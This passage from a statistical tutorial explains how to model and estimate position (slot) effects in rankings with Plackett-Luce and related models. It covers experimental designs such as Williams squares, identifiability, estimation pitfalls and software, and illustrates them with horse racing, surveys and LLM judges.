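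In horse racing, the slot is a horse's draw, its place in the starting gate, which changes from race to race. Dong and colleagues analysed 6,328 races in Hong Kong with 4 to 14 runners each, drawn from 2,814 horses. They rescaled the draw to run from 0 to 1 within each race and estimated a single coefficient of −0.187, so moving from 0 to 1 multiplies a horse's weight by about 0.83. A straight line needs only one coefficient, where separate slot effects would need 13, and it works for fields of different sizes, but it would miss an advantage confined to the middle of the gate. The estimate holds the betting odds fixed. Bettors know the draw, so the odds probably already contain part of its effect, and −0.187 may understate the draw's full effect.

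*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also applied a similar model to language models. It gave AI shopping agents a page of eight products and fitted a conditional logit model, which is a single stage of Plackett-Luce, with terms for position on the page. Position strongly affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because each agent bought only one product, the data can't show whether position would have the same effect on the choice of second place.

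### Why balanced lists still need a slot term

Balanced display orders favour no response systematically, but averaging over them makes preferences look weaker than they are, so the slot effects should still be included. The difference is small in the running example, where the average of 0.444, 0.375 and 0.305 is 0.375, close to the unbiased 0.381, but it is large when the bias is strong.

Liu and colleagues work this out for pairs. Let $D$ be the share of pairs of equally good responses in which the judge picks the first, minus the share in which it picks the second. With balanced display orders and responses close in quality, leaving out the position term multiplies the estimated influence of quality by about $1 - D^2$. The probability of preferring a response rises along an S-shaped curve as its quality improves. A position effect shifts this curve one way when the response comes first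 and the other way when it comes second. The average of the two shifted curves is flatter in the middle than the unshifted curve, so the estimated influence of quality is smaller. A position effect of log 1.5 gives $D = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and a factor of 0.96, which hardly matters. If the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, $D = 0.8$ and the factor is 0.36.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 real judges. They estimated position effects on one set of prompts. On another set, they estimated the influence of quality with and without the position term. Across the judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99. For Llama-4-Scout, adding the position term raised the estimated influence of quality from 0.36 to 0.67. An analyst who ignored position could wrongly conclude that such a judge barely distinguishes good responses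 from bad.

Cai and colleagues add that, in general, no single set of utilities fits the averaged probabilities, because averaging changes the shape of the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities, as well as flattening it. They therefore take a judge's preferences from the utilities in a model that includes the order effect, rather than first averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders.

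### Effects that change as the ranking proceeds

A constant slot effect implies that the pull of slot 1 is as strong in the choice between the last two responses as in the choice of the best. That is doubtful for long lists, where a ranker who tires after finding the best two or three may put the rest down more or less as they come. To describe this, both the influence of quality and the slot effects must be able to change with the stage $t$:

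$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S \text{ at stage } t) = \frac{e^{\alpha_t u_i + \beta_{t,d(i)}}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{\alpha_t u_j + \beta_{t,d(j)}}}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is Benter's exponent, with $\alpha_1 = 1$. It multiplies the utility but not the slot effect, which helps distinguish two kinds of tired ranker. If a ranker chooses at random towards the end, $\alpha_t$ and the slot effects shrink together. If the ranker follows the displayed order instead, $\alpha_t$ shrinks while the slot effects hold steady or grow. A model with free slot effects but no $\alpha_t$ would have to use the same utilities at careful and careless stages, which could distort its slot effects.

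Suppose that in the running example quality counts for half as much at the second stage ($\alpha_2 = 0.5$), while slot 1 multiplies a response's weight by 1.5 at the first stage and by 3 at the second. With C in slot 1, the ranker still puts A first with probability 0.533. At the second stage, B has weight √2 and C has weight 3, so P(A, B, C) falls to 0.171, compared with 0.305 under the constant effect.

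The flexible model has $K-1$ slot effects at each of $K-1$ stages, plus $K-2$ exponents, which makes 71 parameters for nine responses. A smaller version uses one set of slot effects and multiplies it by a single number at each stage after the first. This reduces the total to 22, but assumes that the ranker favors the same slots in later stages as in early ones.

A ranker may also drift down the list, so that the next choice depends on where the last one stood. One further parameter can represent this. At every stage after the first, the response in the slot just after the last one chosen gets a bonus $\gamma$ on top of its utility and slot effect:

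$$u_i + \beta_{d(i)} + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,d(i) = d(s_{t-1}) + 1\,]$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the response chosen at the previous stage, and the last factor is 1 if $i$ is displayed directly after $s_{t-1}$ and 0 otherwise. If the ranker has already chosen the response displayed directly after $s_{t-1}$, no remaining response gets the bonus. The term resembles a Lag 1 model, but it depends on the display position of the last choice rather than its identity, so it needs one parameter instead of many.

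With $\gamma = \log 3$ and without the constant slot effects, P(A, B, C) is 0.490 if B comes directly after A in the displayed list, 0.229 if C does, and 0.381 if A is last. A's slot number makes no difference by itself, so the display orders A, B, C and C, A, B give the same probability.

Drift and constant slot effects can be hard to tell apart, since either can make the ranking look like the display order, but their predictions differ after an unusual choice. Suppose the slot effects decline steadily from slot 1 to slot 5, and the ranker puts the response in slot 3 first. If the responses in slots 2 and 4 are equally good, slot 2 is more likely to come next under constant slot effects, and slot 4 is more likely under drift. Fitting constant slot effects to a ranker who only drifts can mislead. The ranker's first choice is unbiased, but slot 1 comes after no other slot and so never receives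 the drift bonus. The fitted model would tend to show this as a disadvantage for slot 1.

### Effects that depend on the quality of the response

So far, the slot effect is the same for a good response and a bad one. It need not be. If a ranker skims the last slots, a brilliant answer there will lose some of its advantage, and a poor one may escape notice. A scale for each slot can describe this:

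$$(1 + \delta_{d(i)})\,u_i + \beta_{d(i)}$$

One slot serves as the reference, with $\delta = 0$, so this adds $K-1$ parameters to the constant slot effects. A negative $\delta_k$ means that quality counts for less in slot $k$ than in the reference slot. The meaning of $\beta_k$ now depends on where the utilities are centered, because it is the slot effect for a response whose utility is zero. The natural convention is to make the utilities average zero, so that $\beta_k$ is the slot effect for a response of average quality.

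Under that convention, the weights 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. If quality counts for half as much in slot 3 ($\delta_3 = -0.5$) and the slot has no other effect, slot 3 lowers A's weight from 2 to 1.41, raises C's from 0.5 to 0.71 and leaves B's at 1. P(A, B, C) falls from 0.381 to 0.324 when A is in slot 3 and to 0.316 when C is. A constant effect for slot 3 could not lower A's weight and also raise C's, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor.

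*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) develops a related model for pairs, in which the order effect can be larger between stronger competitors. Tournament chess motivated the model, which Glickman demonstrated on US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019.

A constant position effect can shift choice shares more when two products are similarly attractive than when one is clearly better. An effect of 0.62 on the log-odds scale gives the first product 65% of choices when the two are equally attractive. When their utilities differ by 2 and each comes first half the time, the first product gets about 57%, because the better product is usually chosen in either position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how sellers' cues influence AI shoppers, reports a similar pattern. An agent chose the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials,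 and in about 65% of trials in which the cues were weak. These shares alone don't show that the position effect grows when cues are weak. Interactions should be tested on the log-odds scale, and a test on that scale of whether position changed the influence of price found no distortion.

The interaction with $u_i$ multiplies two unknowns, so it does not fit the model of Dong and colleagues, which is linear in its coefficients. The analyst can make it fit by replacing $u_i$ in the interaction with an outside measure of quality, such as a score from a separate rating.

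| Model | Behaviour it describes | Parameters beyond the utilities | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slot effects | Overrating whatever stands in a certain slot | $K-1$ | 4 |
| Slot effects by stage, with a scale on utility | Judging quality at first and following the list later | $(K-1)^2 + K-2$ | 19 |
| Constant slot effects and drift | Moving down the list from the last choice | $K$ | 5 |
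| Constant slot effects and slot by quality | Reading some slots less carefully | $2(K-1)$ | 8 |

Unneeded terms can make a model less accurate. With a simulated judge that had no bias, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* recovered 79% of the truly best items with its bias terms in the model and 86% without them. Analysts with many candidate terms can penalise their coefficients so that most become exactly zero. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory for such a penalty in the dynamic-covariate model, where it applies to the covariate coefficients but not to the utilities. For most data sets, the constant slot effects are the sensible place to start.

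### What best-first and worst-first choices can separate

None of these models explains why a slot attracts choices. A ranker may judge the response in slot 1 to be better than it is, or may notice it more. Both tendencies make that response more likely to be chosen when people pick the best one, so we cannot tell them apart from those choices. The reference order can help separate the two, provided that the experimenter sets it instead of estimating it.

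Suppose the ranker works best first on some lists and worst first on others. Let $q_k$ be the amount by which slot $k$ makes a response seem better, and $a_k$ the amount by which it makes the ranker more likely to pick the response for whatever purpose. In a choice of the best, response $i$ in slot $k$ has the value $u_i + q_k + a_k$. In a choice of the worst, quality counts in reverse, and the value is $-u_i - q_k + a_k$. A slot that seems better therefore changes sign between the two tasks, and a slot that the ranker merely notices more does not. If $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the slot effects estimated from the best and worst choices, then

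$$q_k = \frac{b_k - c_k}{2}, \qquad a_k = \frac{b_k + c_k}{2}$$

If the list shows C in slot 1 and the best-first slot effect is log 1.5, C's chance of coming first rises from 0.143 to 0.2, whether slot 1 makes C seem better or more noticeable. The two explanations predict different chances when the ranker has to pick the worst. C's chance of being picked would be 0.571 without any bias. It falls to 0.471 if slot 1 makes C seem better, and rises to 0.667 if slot 1 makes C more noticeable.

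This derivation assumes that each tendency has the same strength in both tasks and that quality counts equally in both. If people are less consistent about the worst than about the best, the worst-first utilities will be on a smaller scale, and the analyst should rescale $c_k$ to match before combining it with $b_k$.

An estimated reference order cannot replace an imposed one. In an Extended Plackett-Luce model with slot effects, reversing the reference order and taking the reciprocals of the weights also reverses the sign of every slot effect. The two versions often fit almost equally well, so the data may not determine whether the fitted effect of slot 1 is positive or negative.

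The formulas can be applied to published estimates. Campbell and Erdem (2015), in *Position Bias in Best-Worst Scaling Surveys*, asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whom they trusted most and least for information about nanotechnology in food. Each person saw eight lists of five institutions, drawn from 16 in total. Campbell and Erdem modelled each answer as a choice among the 20 pairs of a best and a worst institution, with separate slot constants for best and worst. The constants for worst enter their model with a minus sign, so the table reverses their signs to make a positive number mean "more likely to be chosen as worst". The last two columns give the half-difference and half-sum, which Campbell and Erdem did not calculate.

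| Slot | Effect on best, $b_k$ | Effect on worst, $c_k$ | Seems better, $q_k$ | Noticed more, $a_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0.005 | −0.105 |
| 4 | −0.07 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 (bottom) | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

People were somewhat more likely to name the institution in the top slot as the most trusted, and also as the least trusted. This tendency to pick the top slot for either choice accounts for about two thirds of its advantage in the best choice. People picked the middle slot less often for both choices, and that position had almost no effect on how good an institution seemed. Values in the "seems better" column are lower for the bottom two slots than for the top two. If the errors in the best and worst constants are independent, the published test statistics imply standard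 errors of roughly 0.02 for the last two columns, so the main entries are larger than chance would readily explain.

These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about psychology. Respondents picked the best and the worst from the same list, so we don't know which they chose first, and the model gave quality the same influence in both choices. The averages also combine people who used position differently. In a second model, Campbell and Erdem estimated that 53% of respondents ignored position, 19% used both position and the institutions, and 27% answered by position alone. Someone in the last group who always marks the top as best and the bottom as worst adds to the "seems better" column without having judged the institutions.

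## Collecting the rankings and fitting the model

To estimate slot effects, an experimenter must record each response's slot and vary the slots enough for the model to separate the effect of a slot from the quality of the response in it.

### What to record

A convenient format for the data has one row for each response in each list. Suppose list 17 shows the responses in the order C, A, B, and the ranker returns the ranking A, B, C.

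| List | Prompt | Ranker | Response | Slot | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 | Judge 1 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 17 | 5 | Judge 1 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | 5 | Judge 1 | B | 3 | 2 |

The data file should record the prompt and ranker for each list, because lists that share either are not independent. It also needs a column for any reference order the experimenter imposes, such as worst first.

The response column can identify either a single text or the system that wrote it. If the same few systems answer every prompt, the analyst can give each system one utility. One shuffled list per prompt is then enough, because the systems change slots from prompt to prompt. But the model then treats differences between a system's good and bad answers as noise, which makes the slot effects look smaller than they are. If each text has its own utility, the experimenter has to repeat each list in another order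 so that the ranker sees the same text in more than one slot.

A rough formula helps in deciding how many lists to collect. With $N$ independent rankings of $K$ responses of similar quality, each appearing equally often in every slot, the standard error of the difference between two slot effects is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)}{N(K-H_K)}}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1K$$

For four responses, the standard error is 0.125 with 200 lists and 0.056 with 1,000. An effect of log 1.5, or about 0.41, would therefore be clear in 200 lists. If the ranker reports only the winner, the standard error is $\sqrt{2K/N}$, or 0.2 for 200 lists of four. The formula assumes a few utilities shared by all the lists. Estimation is harder with a separate utility for every text, as explained below.

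### When the data can separate quality from position

Suppose every list shows the responses in the order C, A, B. It could be that A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1 and position has no effect, or that the responses are equally good and slots 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 4 and 2. Both explanations give the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.381, and they agree on the other five rankings. In general, if the same response always appears in slot $k$, adding any number $c_k$ to the slot's effect and subtracting it from the response's utility changes no probability.

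Dong and colleagues prove that unchanging covariates add nothing to the fit, and their proof also shows how arbitrary the choice between these explanations is. Under the constraint they use to pick one solution, the covariate coefficients come from regressing the plain Plackett-Luce utilities on the covariates, and the new utilities are the residuals. If the covariates are slot indicators and there is only one display order, that regression fits perfectly and the residuals are all zero. The two models then fit the rankings equally well, but plain Plackett-Luce attributes everything to the responses and the constrained model attributes everything to the slots.

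For covariates that do change, Dong and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition. In each list, choose one response as a base and write a row for every other response, containing its utility minus the base's and its covariates minus the base's. Stack the rows from all lists into a matrix $W$, with one column for each of the $n$ responses and one for each of the $d$ covariates. If the utilities sum to zero, the model is identifiable exactly when

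$$\operatorname{rank}(W) = n + d - 1$$

This requires that the lists connect all the responses, that no covariate is a linear combination of the others, and that no linear combination of covariates matches a difference in utilities throughout the data.

With three responses and two free slot effects ($\beta_3 = 0$), the matrix must have rank 4. The order C, A, B supplies only two rows, and adding the order A, B, C supplies two more.

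| List | Comparison | Utilities | Slot effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | B with A | $u_B - u_A$ | $-\beta_2$ |
| C, A, B | C with A | $u_C - u_A$ | $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ |
| A, B, C | B with A | $u_B - u_A$ | $\beta_2 - \beta_1$ |
| A, B, C | C with A | $u_C - u_A$ | $-\beta_1$ |

Subtracting the first row from the third cancels the utilities and leaves $2\beta_2 - \beta_1$, and subtracting the second from the fourth leaves $\beta_2 - 2\beta_1$. These two quantities determine both slot effects, so two orders are enough here. If the second list were instead B, A, C, the reverse of the first, the same subtractions would give $\beta_1$ and $-\beta_1$, which don't determine $\beta_2$. A would be in the middle of both lists, so its utility could not be separated from the effect of slot 2.

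When all lists for a prompt contain the same $K$ responses, there is a quicker check. Two slots are linked if some response has appeared in both. The data identify all the slot effects if every slot is linked to every other, directly or through other slots. Reversing a list of four links slot 1 with slot 4 and slot 2 with slot 3, but does not link the two pairs. A study that shows each prompt's responses only in one order and its reverse therefore cannot compare slot 1 with slot 2 on this basis, however many prompts it has. Moving each response down one place, and the last to the front, links all the slots.

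Dong and colleagues also give a sufficient condition based on triangles of comparisons, so a study of pairs doesn't always need swaps. Let A, B and C again have weights 4, 2 and 1, and let the first slot multiply a weight by 1.5. A judge sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, and never sees a pair in the reverse order. The odds that the judge prefers the first response are 3, 3 and 6. Without a position effect, the odds of A over C would equal the product of the other two, which is 9. The ratio 9/6 recovers the 1.5. With one covariate, the condition is that all the responses are connected and that the covariate differences around some triangle do not sum to zero. This method is fragile because any failure of the utilities to add up around the triangle looks like a position effect, whereas showing the same pair in both orders doesn't depend on a third response.

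Even identifiable parameters may lack finite estimates. According to the existence theorem of Dong and colleagues, a unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when, for every nonzero $(u, v)$ with $\sum_i u_i = 0$, some list $e$ contains a response $i$ that ranks above a response $j$ although

$$u_i + x_{e,i}^\top v < u_j + x_{e,j}^\top v$$

The existence condition requires the rankings to contradict every way of scoring responses and slots at least once. If a ranker always puts the response in slot 1 first, no ranking contradicts the scoring that gives slot 1 one point and everything else none. The likelihood then keeps rising as $\beta_1$ grows, and the estimate is infinite. An experimenter can check the rank condition before collecting any rankings because it depends only on the lists shown, but the existence condition also depends on the rankings themselves.

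### Choosing the display orders

Four outputs can be listed in 24 orders. Showing all 24 balances everything but requires collecting many rankings. Rotation uses only four orders and puts each output in each slot once. A design named after the statistician E. J. Williams does the same with four orders, and each output also directly follows every other output once.

| List | Rotation | Williams square |
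|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

Both designs put each response in each slot once, which is enough to identify constant slot effects. In the rotation, however, B comes directly after A in three lists and never directly before it. In the Williams square, each response comes directly after each of the others exactly once. If the ranker drifts down the list from one pick to the next, the rotation would repeatedly favor B for second place behind A, and the analyst could mistake this for a similarity between the two texts. The Williams square would spread that advantage evenly over B, C and D.

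In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) identify an order effect that rotation misses completely. For example, A might gain from appearing anywhere before B, B from appearing before C, and C from appearing before A. The lists ABC, BCA and CAB have the same circular order, so this effect is the same in all three, and an analyst who used only those lists would attribute it to the responses. Reversing a list reverses the circular order and exposes the effect. The Williams square for four responses contains the reverse of each of its lists.

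Yuan and Yuan ran five open-weight judges on 500 prompts, each with four candidate responses shown in all 24 possible orders. They measured how much the judges' choice probabilities varied with the order, and how much of that variance remained after averaging over a smaller set of orders.

| Design | Lists | Equal use of slots | Equal use of neighbours | Order variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
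| All orders | 24 | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Random orders | 4 | On average | On average | 21.7% |
| Two random lists and their reverses | 4 | On average | On average | 11.4–21.4% |
| Rotation | 4 | Yes | No | 6.0–10.8% |
| Williams square | 4 | Yes | Yes | 3.3–7.7% |

The Williams square left the least variance for all five judges. Rotation still removed about nine tenths of the variance, which suggests that slot balance accounts for most of the reduction at this list length. These figures are for averages of choice probabilities, though, and an analyst who fits a model with slot terms needs a balanced design less.

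*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) provides some evidence that a Williams square adds little when the model already accounts for position. The paper studies judges that accept or reject items one after another in a shared prompt, and simulates the search for the best of six items with settings fitted to two real judges. For the judge with an uneven position profile, averaging the verdicts identified the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with a Williams square than with random orders. The square brought no gain for the judge with a nearly flat profile, and little for an estimator that already modelled position. The task differs from ranking, but the same reasoning applies because the ranking model also adjusts for whatever imbalance random shuffling leaves.

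An odd number of responses also requires two Williams squares instead of one (*The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, 2017), so nine responses require 18 lists. A sensible rule is to use a Williams square for short lists with an even number of responses, and to shuffle each list independently otherwise. The `williams` function in the R package crossdes generates the squares. Randomly assigning responses to the square's letters for each prompt prevents the same systems from always being neighbours in the same list.

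Experimenters have used the design with both language models and people. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented ten therapeutic frameworks to 16 language models in the ten orders of a Williams square, using each order three times for each of 15 cases. *edibble* (2023) gives the example of a study of Japanese compositions that divided the sequences of three such squares among its human raters. Dividing the sequences is usually necessary with people, because they would remember a list if they had to rank it four times.

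Orders should also be assigned to rankers at random. Alaska rotates the candidates on its ballots from one state house district to the next, so a candidate's slot depends on where the voters live. *Online Appendix for “Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates”* instead assumes an independent shuffle for each voter. It also shows that, with ten candidates, estimating the effect of a slot separately for every alternative slot and every arrangement of the other nine candidates would require 3,265,920 comparisons, so an analyst needs some simplifying assumption. The constant slot model assumes that the effect doesn't depend on how the other responses are arranged.

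### Two orders and three judges

The simplest balanced design shows a pair of responses in both orders. *BayesJudge* builds its estimate of position bias on such swaps. Each pair has a parameter $\theta$ for the preference for A over B and a parameter $\tau$ for the tendency to call a tie, and each judge has a position effect $\beta$. The judge's possible verdicts have these weights:

| Order shown | A wins | Tie | B wins |
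|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | $e^{\theta + \beta}$ | $e^{\tau}$ | $e^{-\theta - \beta}$ |
| B, A | $e^{\theta - \beta}$ | $e^{\tau}$ | $e^{-\theta + \beta}$ |

The log-odds of A over B are $\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta$ in the first order and $\ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$ in the second. Hence

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA}}{4}$$

With only the first order, we can add any number to $\theta$ and subtract it from $\beta$ without changing the log-odds. This is the same problem that a fixed order causes.

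The position effect shifts the log-odds by $2\beta$, so $2\beta$ corresponds to $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ in the slot model. The published estimates imply that, when they don't call a tie, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pick the second of two equally good summaries 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. Treating $\beta$ itself as the log-odds would give lower percentages.

The data came from SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with summaries by 16 systems. *BayesJudge* drew 1,000 pairs of summaries and asked each judge about every pair in both orders. The temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was zero.

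A short calculation can check the estimates without any fitting. Call a pair a "front" pair if the judge chooses the first summary in both orders, and a "back" pair if it chooses the second in both. If the two verdicts are independent given $\theta$ and $\tau$, the probability of a front pair is proportional to $e^{\theta+\beta} \times e^{-\theta+\beta} = e^{2\beta}$. The probability of a back pair is proportional to $e^{-\theta-\beta} \times e^{\theta-\beta} = e^{-2\beta}$. The denominators are the same, and $\theta$ has cancelled. The ratio is therefore $e^{4\beta}$ for every pair, whatever the quality of the summaries, and

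$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{\text{front}}{\text{back}}$$

| Judge | Front | Back | Estimate from counts | *BayesJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −1.67 | −2.35 |

The estimates for the first two judges agree well with the check, and their count estimates have standard errors of about 0.05. *BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek as effectively position-invariant because DeepSeek's credible band includes zero, but the counts suggest a small preference for the second summary. If the pairs were independent, an unbiased judge would produce a split at least as uneven as 38 to 68 only about 0.5% of the time. Many pairs share an article or a summary, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

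For Claude, the count estimate depends on a single front pair. Two front pairs would have given −1.50, and none would have given minus infinity. An exact 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to −1.2, which includes the published −2.35. The published estimate also uses information that the ratio ignores. *BayesJudge* gives $\theta$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ standard normal priors, which limit how far apart the summaries can be in quality, so the number of back pairs becomes evidence about $\beta$. Its algorithm also sets each pair's $\theta$ and $\tau$ at their best-fitting values instead of averaging over them, which can distort $\beta$. In its simulation, a judge with a true effect of 2.0 received an estimate of 1.40. Claude therefore clearly prefers the second summary, but the exact size of that preference is uncertain.

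### The same check for longer lists

The cancellation works for any design that puts each of $K$ responses in each slot once, including rotations and Williams squares. Let $N_a$ be the number of prompts for which the response in slot $a$ comes first in all $K$ lists. Every response wins once in such a set, so the numerators multiply to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} e^{u_i + \beta_a} = e^{u_1 + \cdots + u_K}\, e^{K\beta_a}$$

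The product of the denominators is the same whichever slot wins. Dividing the expected counts for slots $a$ and $b$ leaves $e^{K(\beta_a - \beta_b)}$, which gives

$$\hat\beta_a - \hat\beta_b = \frac{1}{K} \ln \frac{N_a}{N_b}$$

If slot 1 wins all four rotations for 60 prompts and slot 4 does so for 20, the estimated difference is ¼ ln 3 ≈ 0.27, with a standard error of $\frac14\sqrt{1/60 + 1/20} \approx 0.06$. For $K = 2$, the formula gives half the logarithm of the ratio of front to back counts, which is twice *BayesJudge*'s $\beta$, as expected.

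The formula assumes that the slot effects are the same for all prompts and that, given the utilities, the winners of the $K$ lists are independent. Independence would fail if all the lists were in one conversation and the judge could see its earlier answers. The formula uses only first places, so it also suits judges that name a winner without ranking the rest. However, it discards most of the data. With four equally good responses and no bias, a given slot wins all four lists for only one prompt in 256. The check is practical when the lists are short or the bias is strong.

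### Three ways to get the wrong slot effect

#### One free utility for every response

If an analyst with 1,000 swapped pairs uses ordinary maximum likelihood to fit one slot effect and a separate utility difference for each pair, the estimated slot effect will be twice as large as it should be.

The reason is visible in the likelihood. Ignore ties, and write $\delta = \beta_1 - \beta_2$. A pair in which the same response wins both times can be fitted perfectly by an infinite utility difference, so it contributes nothing. For a front or back pair, the best-fitting utility difference is exactly zero. Each front pair then has the likelihood $(1 + e^{-\delta})^{-2}$ and each back pair $(1 + e^{\delta})^{-2}$, and the maximum is at

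$$\hat\delta = \ln \frac{\text{front}}{\text{back}}$$

The fit would give twice the correct value, which for GPT-4o-mini's counts means −2.31 instead of −1.16. Adding more pairs does not help, because each pair adds another utility to estimate from two verdicts.

Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. Showing each prompt in four orders instead of two therefore reduces the bias, but adding more prompts in two orders does not. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) adds that the problem disappears if the number of separate intercepts stays fixed as the data grow. A leaderboard with one utility for each of 20 systems meets this condition.

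If every response needs its own utility, the analyst can use a conditional likelihood, which compares only outcomes in which each response has the same number of wins as in the data, so the utilities cancel. Suppose the lists are (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), and that A wins two of them and B wins one. B could have won any of the three lists, and the winning slots would differ in each case.

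| List that B wins | Winning slots | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 2 | $e^{2\beta_2 + \beta_3}$ |
| B, C, A | 1, 1, 2 | $e^{2\beta_1 + \beta_2}$ |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 3 | $e^{\beta_1 + 2\beta_3}$ |

The conditional probability of the observed outcome is its weight divided by the sum of the three. This uses far more of the data than counting the prompts for which one slot wins every time, and for swapped pairs it reduces to the front and back counts. It works only for first places, because at later stages the denominator depends on which response the ranker has already removed, so the utilities no longer cancel.

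A random-effects model can use whole rankings. The analyst assumes that the utilities come from a particular kind of distribution, such as a normal, estimates its spread, and averages the likelihood over the possible utilities instead of choosing the best-fitting one for each response. Random display orders justify part of this assumption, since they make quality independent of slot. They don't guarantee that the utilities are normally distributed, and the estimate can be less accurate if the true distribution is far from normal. Assuming a distribution also lets the analyst compare slots that repeated lists fail to link, such as slots 1 and 2 in a study that uses only reversals.

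#### Repeats that contain no new information

At temperature zero, a judge will usually give the same answer each time it sees the same list. Counting ten such repeats as ten separate rankings makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Repeats at a higher temperature vary, but they still share any peculiarities of the prompt. Extra calls are better used on new prompts or new orderings of the list.

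A deterministic judge also changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose a judge picks the first response whenever $\theta_t + b > 0$, where $\theta_t$ is that response's advantage in quality on pair $t$ and $b$ is a fixed position effect. If $b$ is negative, the judge can pick the second response in both orders but never the first in both, because $\theta_t + b$ and $-\theta_t + b$ cannot both be positive. GPT-4o-mini chose the first summary in both orders 27 times at temperature zero, so its position effect must have varied between pairs or orders, unless its answers were not fully deterministic. The fitted probabilities describe this variation and would not predict the result of asking the same question again.

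The safest way to estimate standard errors is to resample whole prompts, with all their lists, and refit the model each time. Li and Ding do the equivalent with whole batches of items. In one simulation where two groups of items did not truly differ, tests at the 5% level based on such resampling gave false positives 18.2% of the time with 30 batches and 6.0 to 8.2% of the time with more batches. Resampling the lists of a Williams square individually would destroy its balance, so they have to be resampled together.

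#### Estimates that run to infinity

If Claude's one front pair had had the opposite result, its estimated effect would have been infinite. *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) restates the classical result that infinite estimates occur in multinomial logistic regression if and only if the data have a pattern statisticians call separation. It also warns against the common practice of dropping the variable responsible, which here would mean deleting the slot with the strongest bias. The problem can also be missed, because a program may stop at a large finite estimate with an enormous standard error.

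A penalty on large effects keeps the estimates finite. The usual choice is the penalty David Firth proposed in 1993. It multiplies the likelihood by Jeffreys' prior, as *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) explains. For the front and back counts, this means adding one half to each. Claude's estimate becomes ¼ ln(1.5/794.5) ≈ −1.57, and with no front pairs it would have been −1.84.

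Another option is a ridge penalty, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) describes how to fit it in ordinary software by adding weighted pseudo-observations to the data. It is better to make the slot effects sum to zero than to fix the last one at zero. With the last one fixed, the penalty pulls every other slot towards it, and the result depends on the choice of reference slot.

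Estimated utilities can also be infinite when a response always wins or always loses. Turner and colleagues' R package PlackettLuce prevents this by adding an imaginary item that both beats and loses to every real item. Each of these results counts as half a ranking by default. In data from 36 motor races, this gave finite estimates for four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. The imaginary item keeps only the utilities finite, so a slot effect needs its own penalty.

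### Software

The main function of PlackettLuce fits one worth per item and does not accept covariates. The package's documentation describes a newer function, `pladmm`, which models the log-worths with item covariates, but these belong to the item, not to its position in a particular list. `pladmm` is also experimental and lacks the imaginary item. The change log on R-universe shows only minor changes in the two releases since, the latest in March 2026.

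When slot effects are constant, the easiest way to fit the model is as a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A Cox model compares each patient who dies with those still alive at that moment. Its likelihood is exactly that of Plackett-Luce if each response is treated as a patient, its rank as the time of death, and each list as a separate stratum. The analyst can take the table of lists, responses, slots and ranks described above, add an indicator for every response and slot except one reference response and one reference slot, and run R's `coxph`. Turner and colleagues mention two functions called `rologit` that do the conversion automatically, one in Stata and the other in the R package ROlogit. The method slows down when there are many items and many different rankings. On 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi without covariates, ROlogit took 11 seconds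 and PlackettLuce took 1.4.

Dong and colleagues have published code that fits their model by alternately updating the utilities and the covariate coefficients, holding one fixed while updating the other. The log-likelihood is concave, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The R package prefmod can also fit order effects in rankings, but it uses a different extension of Bradley-Terry, and the suggested maximum in its documentation is about eight items.

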